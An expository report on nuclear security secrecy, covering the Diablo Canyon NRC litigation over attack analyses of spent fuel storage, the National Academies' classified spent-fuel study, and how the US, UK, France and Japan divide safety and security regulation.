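The four commissioners who took part split evenly on whether the representatives should first have to prove to the appeal board that the information came from elsewhere, so they left the board to decide. One of them, Peter Bradford, pointed out that PG&E's employees had also seen the plan but did not have to sign the affidavit and faced no NRC penalty for discussing the plan. Nobody had shown that the objectors were less trustworthy than the employees.

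### An attack on spent fuel

The next dispute began in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, when PG&E applied to store used reactor fuel at Diablo Canyon in steel and concrete casks. The Mothers for Peace and other objectors wanted the NRC to study what an attack on the casks would do to the surrounding area.

They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions and to tell the public they have done so. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment. If the agency finds a significant effect, it must write a much longer environmental impact statement.

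The NRC refused to consider attacks in its environmental review. It gave four reasons: an attack was too remote a consequence of granting a licence, nobody could determine the risk, NEPA did not require a "worst-case" analysis, and a public process was the wrong place to discuss security secrets.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006) rejected all four of the NRC's reasons, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He found it hard to reconcile the NRC's claim that attacks were "remote and speculative" with its "top to bottom" review of security against them. He also thought the NRC could study the likely methods and effects of an attack without calculating its exact probability. The design basis threat had required plants to do something similar for decades.

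Thomas accepted that the NRC might have to keep some of its findings secret, but this did not explain why it would not let the public contribute information of its own. A local group can tell an agency about a weakness without learning any secrets. The court sent the case back to the NRC and left it free to choose a suitable procedure, even a limited one.

The commissioners gave their staff 90 days to prepare a new assessment, and the final version came out in August 2007. The staff considered attacks including a large aircraft crash and a ground assault. They calculated that even the most severe plausible attack would expose the nearest resident, about a mile and a half away, to less than 5 rem of radiation over 50 years. American rules allow a nuclear worker to receive 5 rem in one year. The staff therefore found no significant effect and did not write an impact statement.

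The group's expert, Gordon Thompson, described a much worse attack. He said someone with commonly used weapons could pierce a cask and set fire to the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel, and the fallout could make about 7,500 square kilometres uninhabitable. The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate land contamination, but most of the difference between their estimates probably came from the attacks they assumed, and the details of the staff's scenarios were secret.

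### Can anyone challenge a conclusion without its sources?

The draft assessment named none of the security studies behind it. The staff later listed 17 of them by title. In January 2008 the commissioners ordered the staff to review the documents, release what they could and give a legal reason for each deletion. But the commissioners refused to show the restricted parts to the group's representatives, even under a protective order. The group had told the NRC that its lawyer and one of its experts already held the appropriate security clearances.

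One lead the group found in the redacted documents was a 2004 memo on a different class of nuclear facility. Curran and colleagues took the memo to mean that analysts could ignore attacks that would not kill anyone quickly. The staff acknowledged that they had referred to the memo's criteria when choosing assumptions for their dose calculation. The group concluded that the staff had screened out attacks that would mainly contaminate land. The staff denied this and told the commissioners they had selected attacks based on credibility.

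Another document described an indicator called "Ease", which scores an attack by the time, complexity and technology it requires. The group feared that the staff had used this indicator to exclude difficult attacks, even though well-funded terrorists might attempt one. The group could not tell from the redacted text whether the staff had done so. The commissioners declined to hear the argument, partly because the group raised it late.

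At the public hearing in July 2008, Dale Klein, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked the staff's lawyer how the staff had estimated the amount of radioactive material an attack would release. She replied that she could not discuss it in a public meeting, according to the NRC's transcript, *Diablo Canyon Subpart K Proceeding, Oral Arguments* (2008). Secrecy kept even the chairman from getting an answer at the hearing, but he could ask again in private, an option the objectors did not have.

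The staff also wrote that because the attacks they had considered were secret, the group's suspicion that they had overlooked credible ones was "factually unsupported". If the NRC accepts that reasoning, any challenge to withheld evidence will fail.

### The NRC's case for refusing

In October 2008 three of the four commissioners rejected the group's remaining challenge. They wrote in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *CLI-08-26 Memorandum and Order* (2008) that environmental law did not require them to reveal security information, and that the benefit of doing so would not justify the risk "even under protective order". They had read the secret documents and found the choice of attacks reasonable, and they did not think showing the documents to the group would help the commission judge the assessment.

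They had also argued that people can imagine an almost limitless number of attacks, and that a hearing could not compare them without using classified information and SGI. This objection is stronger than the general fear of leaks, because a hearing about which weapons could breach a cask, with experts on both sides correcting each other, would produce a document very useful to an attacker.

The extra readers themselves might have added little risk. Suppose 100 people already know a secret, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak is then about 1% a year. Adding a lawyer and an expert who are equally trustworthy would raise it to about 1.02%. That is a small increase for one case, but it leaves out the risk from the extra copies and transcripts that a hearing creates. The NRC also had to consider that objectors elsewhere would ask for the same access.

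Curran and colleagues pointed out that the NRC already shared security requirements with the companies that run plants, and sometimes invited the companies to comment before imposing the requirements. The NRC could reply that companies need this information to guard their plants, whereas objectors do not. But what the objectors were asking to do is closer to commenting on a proposed requirement than to guarding a plant.

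In 1980 the commissioners rejected PG&E's argument that as few people as possible should see the plan. In 2008 they wrote that earlier cases in which the NRC had shared classified information were different, because objectors in those cases were challenging a plant's compliance with security requirements and needed the information to do so. Nobody had claimed that the new fuel store would break the NRC's safety or security rules.

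This distinction is reasonable when judging how useful the information would be, but a leak would be no more dangerous in an environmental case. In 2002 the objectors had also asked the NRC to examine protection against attack across the whole Diablo Canyon site before it licensed the store. The NRC told them this was the wrong proceeding, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2006.

Gregory Jaczko, the commissioner who dissented, thought the majority had presented a false choice between protecting secrets and meeting its environmental duties. He proposed a closed session with cleared representatives of each side to decide whether the staff's analysis already covered the fire Thompson described. At the hearing, he had asked the staff a technical question about such a fire. They first said the subject was SGI, and later that they would need an outside contractor to answer.

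Jaczko also doubted that the commissioners' private review was a good substitute. He wrote that they had set up no process for reviewing together, and that he knew of no discussion among them about what they had found. His account weakens the majority's claim to have checked the staff's choice of attacks, though it does not show that the choice was wrong.

### What the court decided in 2011

The Mothers for Peace went back to the Ninth Circuit and asked it to order a closed hearing. They accepted that NEPA did not entitle the general public to security secrets. But the Atomic Energy Act gave them, as an affected party, a right to a hearing, and they argued that sharing documents with cleared representatives in a closed hearing would not be public disclosure.

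In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), Judge Thomas again wrote for the court, this time ruling for the NRC. NEPA gives no right to a hearing, and it lets an agency withhold any document exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on access to government records. The Atomic Energy Act provides for hearings but does not specify how the NRC must run them. Since neither law required a closed hearing, the NRC could decide whether to hold one, and the court found that it had not abused that discretion.

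Thomas relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case, *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, about a Navy site that could store nuclear weapons. The Court held that an agency may have to consider environmental effects in making a decision and still keep its analysis secret. Jaczko had thought the case was a poor comparison because the Navy could not admit whether there were weapons at the site, while everyone knew that Diablo Canyon would store spent fuel. Thomas acknowledged the difference but thought the principle still applied. He also declined to treat the parties to a hearing differently from the general public, a distinction the group's argument depended on.

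The court said that the NRC could reasonably think a closed hearing would be unsafe, but did not itself say that it would have been. The NRC may still hold one in another case. The court also did not decide whether each document was exempt from disclosure. It assumed the exemptions were valid because the group had not contested them.

At oral argument, the group's lawyer said she was not interested in a new study of land contamination and health effects unless the NRC also considered more kinds of attack. The court upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a hearing on other attacks, so it did not decide whether the existing study was adequate. It also did not decide whether Thompson's scenario was realistic. It did question the NRC's claim that comparing attacks in a hearing would be impracticable.

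### Seeing evidence, submitting it and getting reasons

The rulings are easier to understand if one distinguishes between seeing the agency's evidence, submitting one's own, and receiving reasons for the decision. In 1980 the commissioners let the group's representatives see evidence. The 2006 judgment was mainly about submitting evidence, since the court objected that the NRC would not listen to what the group had to say about attacks. In 2011 the court confirmed that the NRC had to consider the group's information but could keep its own information secret.

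Submitting evidence is of limited use to someone who cannot see the agency's own. Thompson could describe a fire from public sources, but he could not find out whether the staff had already analysed that scenario. He may have been repeating their work, and if they had dismissed the scenario because of a mistaken assumption, he could not correct it. The staff told the commissioners that they knew about the scenario and that it did not change their conclusion. The court accepted this as evidence that the NRC had considered the scenario.

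The group also received only part of the reasoning. The staff published their estimated dose, described how the casks were built and explained why the weather at the site would disperse a release. They named the computer model they had used, which is widely available. But one of the model's inputs is the amount of radioactive material that escapes, and the staff kept that number secret, so nobody outside could repeat the calculation.

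The law required little more. In 2006 the court found that the NRC's rules required only a timely decision on a hearing request, not an answer to each of the objectors' arguments. In 2011 it upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing because it could follow the agency's reasoning, even if the orders were not ideally clear.

An agency can often give fuller reasons without releasing the documents behind them. For example, the NRC could have said publicly whether its analysis included a fire in the fuel's zirconium tubes. Saying that it did would have answered much of the group's complaint, but saying that it didn't might have told attackers what to try. If the NRC answered only when the answer was reassuring, people could infer the other answer from its silence. Jaczko's closed session would have avoided this problem, because cleared representatives could have heard the answer and questioned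 it. An agency that doesn't want objectors to attend could ask independent cleared experts to do this instead. Either way, the public would have to rely on people who couldn't repeat everything they had heard.

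## Can cleared outside experts check secret evidence and still inform the public?

Congress tried this with spent nuclear fuel several years before the NRC turned down the closed hearing on Diablo Canyon. In late 2003 it asked the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, how safely American plants stored their spent fuel. Some analysts had warned that plants packed too much fuel into their cooling pools. If an accident or an attack drained a pool, the zirconium tubes around the fuel could overheat and catch fire. NRC staff and the nuclear industry replied that dense packing was safe and secure.

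Congress wanted a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary for the public within twelve. The NRC and DHS sponsored the study, so the agency under review helped pay for it.

### How the committee worked

The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) is the public version of a study by 15 experts. They met six times between February and June 2004, mostly in closed sessions because speakers presented classified information. Three meetings also had open sessions, where companies, independent analysts and members of the public could speak. Small groups visited four American plants and two German storage sites.

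The committee had little time to do its own calculations. It mainly reviewed analyses by the NRC, DHS, the industry and others, and asked whether they were objective, complete and credible. Most of the NRC's studies were unfinished, so members had to rely on briefings and on questioning the specialists.

However, they did not have to accept the NRC's list of attacks. According to the National Research Council, they added their own scenarios and some that people had suggested at the open meetings. For each type of attack, they looked for the worst physically realistic case, even if the attackers would need great skill or luck. The objectors at Diablo Canyon had wanted someone to do this, but there the NRC's staff chose the attacks and kept the details secret.

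Even cleared experts did not get everything they asked for. The National Research Council reported that its committee could not obtain some information, such as the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gave the committee too little information to judge the security improvements plants had made since September 11, so the committee recommended that someone independent of both the commission and the industry examine them.

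The committee could talk to analysts whom the secrecy rules kept apart. The NRC's contractor, Sandia National Laboratories, and the industry's research institute, EPRI, were separately studying what happens when an aircraft hits a plant. EPRI could not see Sandia's physical tests, which would have helped it check its models. The National Research Council recounts that when EPRI finished, the NRC declared the results Safeguards Information (SGI), and some of the people who had produced them lost access to them.

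### Fuel pools, dry casks and the NRC's reply

The committee concluded that a successful attack on a fuel pool would be difficult but possible. If the attack started a fire that spread through the fuel, the fire could release a large amount of radioactive material. The National Research Council said plants could make such a fire less likely by surrounding the hottest fuel with cooler fuel and by installing water sprays that would work even if the building were badly damaged.

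Dry casks have advantages over pools because air cools them without pumps and they divide the fuel among many strong containers. But fuel must spend about five years in a pool before it can go into a cask. The committee found little difference between cask designs and thought terrorists would struggle to steal enough fuel for a significant dirty bomb. It did not recommend moving fuel into casks sooner, a step it thought would need further study.

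In March 2005 the NRC told Congress that the study supported its own finding that spent fuel storage was safe and secure. But it also reported "a number of areas" of disagreement with the committee, according to a later summary by NRC staff. The committee wanted the NRC to make sure that plants promptly rearranged their fuel, whereas the NRC had only recommended that they consider it. Representative David Price questioned that choice in a letter (Price, 2005). NRC staff also said the public had no "need to know" about the vulnerability studies, while the committee thought the NRC could safely describe the general kinds of threat it was considering and the general steps it was taking.

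The NRC published its criticism about three weeks before the public version of the study, so at first the public could read only the NRC's side of the argument. The study's director called the criticism "an incomplete and less-than-accurate characterisation" of the findings, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

### The delay

The committee met its six-month deadline in July 2004, so the public version was due around January 2005, but it did not appear until 6 April. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2016) attributed the delay to an extended security review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC (2005) told Price that it had been discussing its concerns with the committee since August 2004. The title of NC WARN's *Coalition Decries Withholding of Report Damaging to Nuclear Industry* (2005) suggests that a coalition of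 campaigners suspected another motive. In *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel*, Representative Edward Markey (2005) welcomed the end of the NRC's "unreasonable objections."

The NRC's review seems to have delayed the study more than it weakened it. The public version contains every finding and recommendation, some slightly reworded, but leaves out details that could help an attacker. The committee said it was an accurate summary, and the NRC told Markey that the public version kept the "vast majority" of the information in the draft the agency had reviewed. The study also had some political effect. By June the House had passed a spending bill that would give the NRC another $21 million to carry out the recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

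### What had changed by 2016

After the Fukushima accident, a new committee of the National Academies reviewed how the NRC and the industry had responded to the recommendations. It found that they had followed the engineering advice much more fully than the advice on analysing attacks and inviting outside review.

| Recommendation | Progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Rearrange fuel in the pools | The NRC had told plants to do this within 60 days of a reactor shutdown, unless they could show it was impossible or did not apply |
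| Provide water sprays | Plants had made plans, but these might fail if nobody could reach the pool |
| Share more information with the industry | Much improved |
| Analyse the attacks on pools described in the classified report | Not done |
| Have independent experts examine security | Not done |
| Use new studies of attacks on dry casks to improve the rules | Studies continuing, but the NRC had delayed work on the rules by five years |

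Industry staff had the most access. The NRC had sponsored security clearances for key people at plant operators and cask suppliers, and it regularly gave industry groups intelligence about threats. An industry representative said the companies were satisfied with what they received.

The NRC's staff argued that the force-on-force exercises and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards already provided independent reviews of security. The 2016 committee did not accept either as a substitute for an independent review. The exercises test whether guards are trained and ready, which is only part of a plant's security, and the advisory committee does not review security at all. The 2016 committee couldn't do the review itself, because the job was outside its remit and needed more security specialists. It did ask how the NRC knew that its measures against disloyal employees worked, but did not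 get an adequate explanation.

In 2004 the old committee had concluded that nobody could assess the probability of an attack on spent fuel, even in comparison with other risks. The new committee also thought this was too narrow a reason to reject risk assessment. It argued that specialists could still rank possible attacks and make rough estimates, as long as they admitted that the estimates were subjective and very uncertain.

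Reviewers also need to know that a secret study exists before they can ask for it. In 2012 GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to locate all its classified studies of spent fuel. The NRC's chairman, Macfarlane (2012), replied that the agency was considering an index with only enough unclassified information for cleared NRC staff to find each study. An outside committee would need a similar index, or it would have to rely on the agency to tell it which studies to read.

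### What the public learns from mock attacks

Force-on-force exercises provide evidence about a plant's defences without relying on experts to read documents. In the NRC-led exercises, the nuclear industry has supplied the mock attackers, and the NRC has set standards for their training. The exercises were therefore never fully independent of the industry, even before the NRC decided to let operators run them.

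The law requires the NRC to report the results to two congressional committees at least once a year, in classified and unclassified versions. The reports must cover each exercise and anything the plant did to correct a problem. The public version for 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2021), describes the programme and summarises the combined results.

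Combined results help the public judge the industry but not a particular plant. Suppose guards win 19 of 20 exercises, each at a different plant. The public learns that the defences usually hold, but residents near the plant where the guards lost don't learn that it was theirs. The plant's name is withheld so that attackers don't learn it either.

Japan's regulator, the NRA, also had to decide how open to be after security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Some protective equipment there became defective in March 2020, but TEPCO did not report this until January 2021. The NRA asked three foreign advisers how open it should be, and published their advice with its commissioners' replies in *NRA Comments for External Advisors' Advice/Comments* (Fuketa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022).

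Richard Meserve, an adviser and former NRC chairman, recommended the American practice of announcing that a plant has fixed a failing without describing the failing. Another adviser, Andy Hall, would make the announcement only after the plant had removed the weakness. He thought a regulator could say, for example, that a plant had security cameras, but not how many there were or where.

Meserve added that the NRC typically says it did not leave the site until security was satisfactory. Japanese commissioner Akira Ishiwatari thought that his inspectors had probably not stayed that long at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and that they should in future. He also wanted the NRA to announce more of the problems it found.

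Such announcements show that inspectors are finding problems, but not how many they miss. A regulator that announces few failings may oversee secure plants or have poor inspectors. The NRA's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, wrote that treating security as a special subject had made people less accountable and might hide the incompetence of "self-called security specialists". He considered this special treatment a far-reaching cause of the failures at the plant.

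### Who decides when the findings come out?

The NRC had a great deal of control over the spent fuel study. It supplied much of the evidence, refused some requests and decided what the public version could contain. It was also free to criticise the classified report before the public could read the findings.

An agency needs some control over the public wording, because outside experts may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would help an attacker. But the NRC's power was limited, since the committee and Congress both had the classified report and could compare the two versions. If the NRC had changed an important finding, the committee could have refused to call the public version accurate.

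Timing was a bigger weakness, because the NRC could miss Congress's deadline by continuing to object. A stronger rule would make the agency list each passage it wanted to remove, with a reason, by a fixed date. Someone outside the agency could then settle any disputes, as a judge does when a party to a civil case asks to see aviation security information. The experts still couldn't publish classified material when time ran out, but they could publish the findings nobody had challenged. The agency could publish its reply on the same day.

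### A small circle of experts

Few people know how to attack or defend a nuclear plant, and many of them have worked for the government or the industry. One member of the 2004 committee, Robert Bernero, had retired from the NRC. Others had worked for a reactor manufacturer or a nuclear weapons laboratory. Meserve, who had led the NRC during the September 11 attacks, chaired the National Academies' board on radioactive waste. He took no part in overseeing the study, but he and Allison Macfarlane, who later chaired the NRC, were among the 15 outside experts who reviewed its draft.

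These connections did not stop the committee from criticising the NRC, and its members agreed unanimously about the danger of a pool fire. A former regulator may also know which questions the agency would prefer to avoid. The greater worry is that people with similar careers make similar assumptions. The open meetings helped, because people without clearances could suggest attacks the experts had not considered. Meserve's experience suggests that a committee could also recruit more widely. He told the NRA that he had come to security with little background in it, and that he found it usually easier to master than the most complex safety questions.

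Readers can judge these connections only because the National Research Council named the committee members and the reviewers. But it kept the reviewers' comments confidential, so outsiders don't know what the objections were. The National Academies could publish a summary of the main criticisms, with the secrets removed, and say which parts of the evidence each person had seen. When experts disagree, a published dissent shows outsiders that the evidence can be read in more than one way. Jaczko's dissent did this in the Diablo Canyon case, even though he could not reveal the documents.

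### How much is a cleared expert's approval worth?

Someone who can't see the evidence must decide how much to trust the people who can. Suppose 80 out of 100 secret analyses are sound, and a good panel approves 90% of the sound ones and catches 70% of the 20 flawed ones. The panel approves 72 sound analyses and 6 flawed ones, so an outsider who hears that it has approved an analysis can be about 92% confident that the analysis is sound.

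Now suppose the panel shares the agency's assumptions and catches only 20% of the flawed analyses. It approves 72 sound ones and 16 flawed ones, so the outsider's confidence falls to about 82%, barely above the 80% before the review. The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of experts matters so much when nobody else can check their work.

Having a second panel repeat the review gives some protection, but that panel needs the same access as the first. The 2016 committee could not judge the attack scenarios in the classified report because it did not have enough information and the NRC had not analyzed them further. Twelve years after the first committee described those attacks, the public still had to rely on that committee's statement alone that they could drain a fuel pool.

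Outsiders could check other parts of the study more easily. Whether attackers can drain a pool depends on secret details of weapons and buildings, but what happens to hot fuel without water depends largely on physics. The NRC and Sandia later confirmed with experiments and computer models that rearranging the fuel could make a fire less likely, although some of the exact conditions remained secret. An earthquake can also drain a pool, so a plant could have good reason to rearrange its fuel even if its managers doubted the committee's view of terrorists.

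## Do countries with one nuclear regulator do better than countries with two?

There seems to be no good statistical evidence that merged regulators lead to fewer accidents or better-guarded plants, so the comparison has to rest mostly on individual cases. The main attraction of a merged regulator is that it should be able to compare its own safety and security files without a court order or an outside committee, but a merger does not ensure that anyone compares them. In September 2020, security staff at Japan's merged regulator learned that someone had entered a reactor control room with a colleague's identity card, and the regulator's chairman did not hear about it for four months.

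### Who regulates what

| Country | Safety | Security | Nuclear safeguards | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NRC | NRC | NRC | 1975 |
| Canada | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Same | Same | 2000 |
| Sweden | Swedish Radiation Safety Authority | Same | Same | 2008 |
| United Kingdom | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | Same | Same | Together since 2007, as ONR since 2011 |
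| Japan | Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) | Same | Same | 2012, nuclear safeguards 2013 |
| France | Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) | Energy minister, through a senior defence and security official | Same official for national controls | ASNR since 2025 |
| Australia | Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency | Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office | Same as security | Safety agency since 1999, security and safeguards law since 1987 |

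Only some of these single regulators began as a merger of safety and security. Sweden formed its authority by merging its nuclear inspectorate, which already handled both safety and security, with a radiation protection institute. Congress created the NRC to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Britain is the clearest case of a country combining separate safety and security bodies for its power plants.

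Recent reforms have mostly left the boundary between safety and security unchanged. In May 2025 a US executive order required the NRC to reorganise and speed up its licensing, but the agency kept its security work and proposed the new security rules of June 2026. France formed the ASNR through a merger that did not include security.

### Britain brings three offices together

Britain's nuclear safety inspectors used to work for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety. The trade ministry, which set energy policy and sponsored the nuclear industry, ran both the nuclear safeguards office and the security office that checked the defences of nuclear sites.

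In April 2007 the government moved both offices into HSE. The government was merging many small regulators at the time, after a 2005 review by the businessman Philip Hampton argued that firms faced too many separate inspections. The move seems to have had more to do with those mergers than with any particular conflict between safety and security.

HSE turned its nuclear staff into the ONR in 2011, and the ONR became an independent public body in 2014 under the Energy Act 2013. Ministers expected companies to build new reactors, and an independent regulator could more easily recruit and pay specialists. When Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, the ONR also took charge of the national system for tracking nuclear material.

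The merger's effect on security is clearest in the ONR's 2017 Security Assessment Principles. Security regulators had tended to tell sites which measures to install. Under the new principles, the ONR set the required outcome and each site had to show how it would achieve it, which was how the ONR already regulated safety. The IAEA's advisers wrote in 2023 that where regulators have moved security and safety closer together, the same body commonly handles both.

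According to the IAEA's summary of a 2018 meeting of officials from 64 countries, some participants warned that combining prescriptive rules for safety with flexible rules for security, or the reverse, could confuse companies. A company may end up with two methods for achieving similar aims.

The ONR's inspections have since found serious security problems. In 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, over weaknesses in its computer security between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty and a court fined it £332,500. The ONR said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The prosecution shows that the ONR makes at least some security failures public, even when a state-owned company is responsible. But the offences lasted four years, and nobody can say whether a separate security regulator would have acted sooner.

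After Britain merged safety and security regulation, nuclear operators still had to deal with several other regulators. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton criticised nuclear regulation as slow and too complex. It proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make final decisions when a project needs approval from several bodies. Many of its criticisms concerned environmental and planning decisions, which the ONR does not control.

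### France keeps security in a ministry

In France the minister responsible for energy oversees the security of civil nuclear sites through a senior ministry official, the *haut fonctionnaire de défense et de sécurité*. The official's staff examine operators' security arrangements, inspect the sites and check the national accounts of nuclear material. The gendarmerie, a police force with military status, stations armed units at the power plants.

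This arrangement gives security inspectors close links to the police and the intelligence services. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because a minister responsible for the electricity supply may not welcome a finding that a plant needs expensive new walls. The IAEA's safety panel wrote in 2010 that the authorities for both safety and security should be independent of any part of government that promotes nuclear power. Its wording covers "regulator(s)", so the recommendation also applies to countries with two regulators.

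In late 2017 Greenpeace activists broke into two French nuclear plants, Cattenom and Cruas, to show that the buildings holding spent fuel were vulnerable. The National Assembly responded with an inquiry into nuclear safety and security, which reported in July 2018. Its rapporteur, Barbara Pompili, had a background in green politics.

The inquiry ran into the same difficulty as the objectors at Diablo Canyon. Officials and operators declined to answer some of its questions because the answers were defence secrets, so its members could not check whether the fuel buildings would withstand an attack. The members proposed giving some members of parliament access to secret information. They also criticised the division of oversight and recommended giving the safety regulator a role in security. The regulator's chairman at the time had argued for this, pointing out that France was unusual in keeping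 the safety authority out of security.

France did not take the main step. Pompili became the minister responsible for energy in 2020, which put her in charge of the security system she had criticised, but security was still in the ministry when she left in 2022. The safety regulator's one security job, which it had before the inquiry, was protecting radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, from theft and misuse.

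A law of May 2024 then merged the safety regulator with most of IRSN, the public institute that had supplied its technical advice, to form the ASNR, which opened in January 2025. Until then IRSN had advised both the safety regulator and the security authority, so the two drew on the same body of experts. Most of the institute's staff went to the ASNR, while its defence and security specialists moved to the armed forces ministry. The reform may therefore have further separated safety experts from security experts.

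It is unclear how much contact safety and security staff had at the old institute. In an exchange published by Fuketa and colleagues, Philippe Jamet, a French adviser to the NRA, told the Japanese commissioners that he had spent about 15 years at IRSN without being deeply involved in security. Working for the same institute as security specialists had not made him familiar with their subject.

### Japan's merger

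Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012, after the Fukushima accident. It replaced the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) and took over work from other bodies, including nuclear safeguards from the science ministry. The main aim was to make the regulator independent of those promoting nuclear power. Better contact between safety and security staff was at most a secondary aim, since NISA had already handled both safety and security at power plants.

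Safety and security remained separate within the new agency, the NRA. Each operator writes one set of rules for running its plant safely and another for guarding it, and NRA slides show that the agency approves them under separate provisions of the same law. Toyoshi Fuketa, then the chairman, called the second set the security version of the first. People rarely discuss the second set because it is secret.

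Japan's technical support is divided as well. Fuketa told the foreign advisers that the safety department of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a research body, formally supports the NRA, but the agency's security department does not. At the time, France had two regulators and one technical institute, while Japan had one regulator with official technical support only for safety.

### A borrowed identity card

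On 20 September 2020 an employee at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant could not find his identity card, so he took a colleague's from an unlocked place. The gate sounded an alarm because the card did not match him. Security staff then changed the identifying data linked to the card, and he went on to the central control room.

The employee was entitled to enter the control room, so the direct consequences were small, but Fuketa was shocked that staff had overridden a working alarm. At a press conference on 10 February 2021, he said that safety specialists assume equipment will fail, and that security planners should likewise assume somebody will try to use the wrong card. In the NRA's transcript, he treats the employee's behaviour as foreseeable and the lack of a rule on who may change the data as the more serious failure. A merged regulator is supposed to encourage this kind of reasoning,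 but Fuketa could apply it only after he learned of the incident.

The transcript gives the dates on which people at the NRA found out:

| Date | Who learned of the incident |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | The NRA's security staff |
| 23 September | The deputy head of the secretariat |
| About two weeks after the first report | The head of the secretariat |
| 19 January 2021 | The chairman |
| About 23 January | The other commissioners |

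A letter from the NRA to the mayor of Kashiwazaki confirms the first date. TEPCO had reported the incident within a day, so the 120-day delay in telling the chairman arose entirely inside the regulator. Fuketa was unsure when the other commissioners heard.

The timing particularly angered people in the region. On 23 September, two days after the staff learned of the incident, the commissioners agreed to TEPCO's new safety rules for the plant, a step in deciding whether the company was fit to operate it. Fuketa said that the deputy head had heard about the card only after that morning's meeting, and that he did not think anyone had held the news back to speed up the decision. But the formal approval came in October, so there was still time to tell the commissioners.

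Most of the commissioners thought the incident would not have changed the approval, because it broke the security rules and not the safety rules. Fuketa said that using one set of rules to punish a breach of the other would be an abuse of power. At least one commissioner disagreed, because the review had been a chance to question TEPCO's attitude and sloppy security was relevant to that. When the commissioners met TEPCO's president in December, he knew about the card and they did not. Fuketa accepted that they might have questioned him differently if they had known.

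### Why the news stopped

Fuketa said the main cause was that the security staff at first considered the incident less serious than the NRA later did. Nobody outside their unit had the job of checking that judgement. He described the unit's staff as people who shut themselves away in a closed room because they handle protected information, and said a proper second check would require a second security unit.

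He also blamed the commissioners. He had never told the staff to report small security incidents, and the commissioners had little practice handling such information. They might leak secrets if staff gave them more before they had learned what they could say in public. He now considered it a mistake that the agency's quarterly reports on security inspections had listed only the dates of its findings.

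The staff also had few examples to learn from. Fuketa said foreign regulators would explain their methods for rating security incidents but not how they had rated particular ones. So the Japanese security unit had to judge the borrowed card largely on its own, without the foreign precedents a safety inspector can look up when judging a leaking valve.

A second failure at the same plant showed that the problem persisted. On 27 January 2021, TEPCO told the NRA's staff that some intruder detection equipment had stopped working. According to an NRA timeline, the staff confirmed at the time that the substitute measures were effective. On 15 February, TEPCO reported more faults, and two days later the staff told the commissioners that they could not confirm the substitutes worked after all.

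Fuketa had said on 10 February that staff should promptly report even minor security incidents to the commission. By then his staff had known about the faulty detectors for two weeks, and according to the NRA's timeline they took another week to tell him. The total delay was 21 days, much shorter than the earlier 120 days, but the detector failure was much more serious than the card incident. The Japan Times (2021) reported that detectors had failed in 15 places and that the backup was inadequate in ten of them. The NRA provisionally gave the failure its worst rating, the first time it had done so.

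In March 2021 the NRA moved the plant from its lowest category of concern to the fourth, which is for long-lasting or serious deterioration. In April it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, according to slides from the NRA. The plant could not restart while the ban was in force. The NRA lifted it on 27 December 2023, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

The security unit also mishandled confidential papers. In September 2021 a reporter told Fuketa what NRA officials had said about confidential papers thrown away by mistake. Security staff had borrowed the papers without authorization to read them, and nobody had dealt with the possible loss for more than two years. According to the NRA's transcript, Fuketa replied that the agency had to treat its own failings as fairly as it treated those of operators.

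### What the Japanese case proves

The identity card incident is strong evidence that information can fail to reach the people who need it inside a merged regulator. The agency's own chairman gave the dates, even though they embarrassed him. Commissioner Shinsuke Yamanaka later acknowledged a systematic problem in how the secretariat and the commissioners shared information under a new inspection system.

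The case is weaker evidence that the merger was useless. With two regulators, the security agency might never have told the safety commissioners about the card. Fuketa could demand an explanation from his own staff and change what they had to report. Meserve, one of the NRA's foreign advisers, looked at the official timeline and thought the commissioners had engaged appropriately with their staff, which is a fair description of what they did once they knew. The NRA was also able to hold up a plant's restart over poor guarding, even though the plant had passed its safety reviews. A separate security regulator could do the same only if the law gave it the power and it was willing to confront the safety regulator and the energy ministry.

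### The IAEA's position

The IAEA's advisers lean towards a single regulator but don't recommend it for every country. In 2023 they wrote that the work may be easier if the responsible staff are in one organisation, but that how a country allocates the jobs depends on its circumstances. Most countries without nuclear power have a single regulator, though some divide the work by material, with one agency for nuclear material and another for things such as medical radiation sources.

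At the 2018 meeting, officials from countries with merged regulators said that merging let safety and security experts write guidance together, train inspectors together, follow a single inspection plan and spot contradictory rules before publishing them. But participants also said that people could work in isolation within one regulator as well as across several. They did not agree on a model, and some countries intended to keep the one they had. Because the officials were describing their own systems, their accounts are useful for understanding what a merged regulator can do but are poor evidence that most merged regulators do it.

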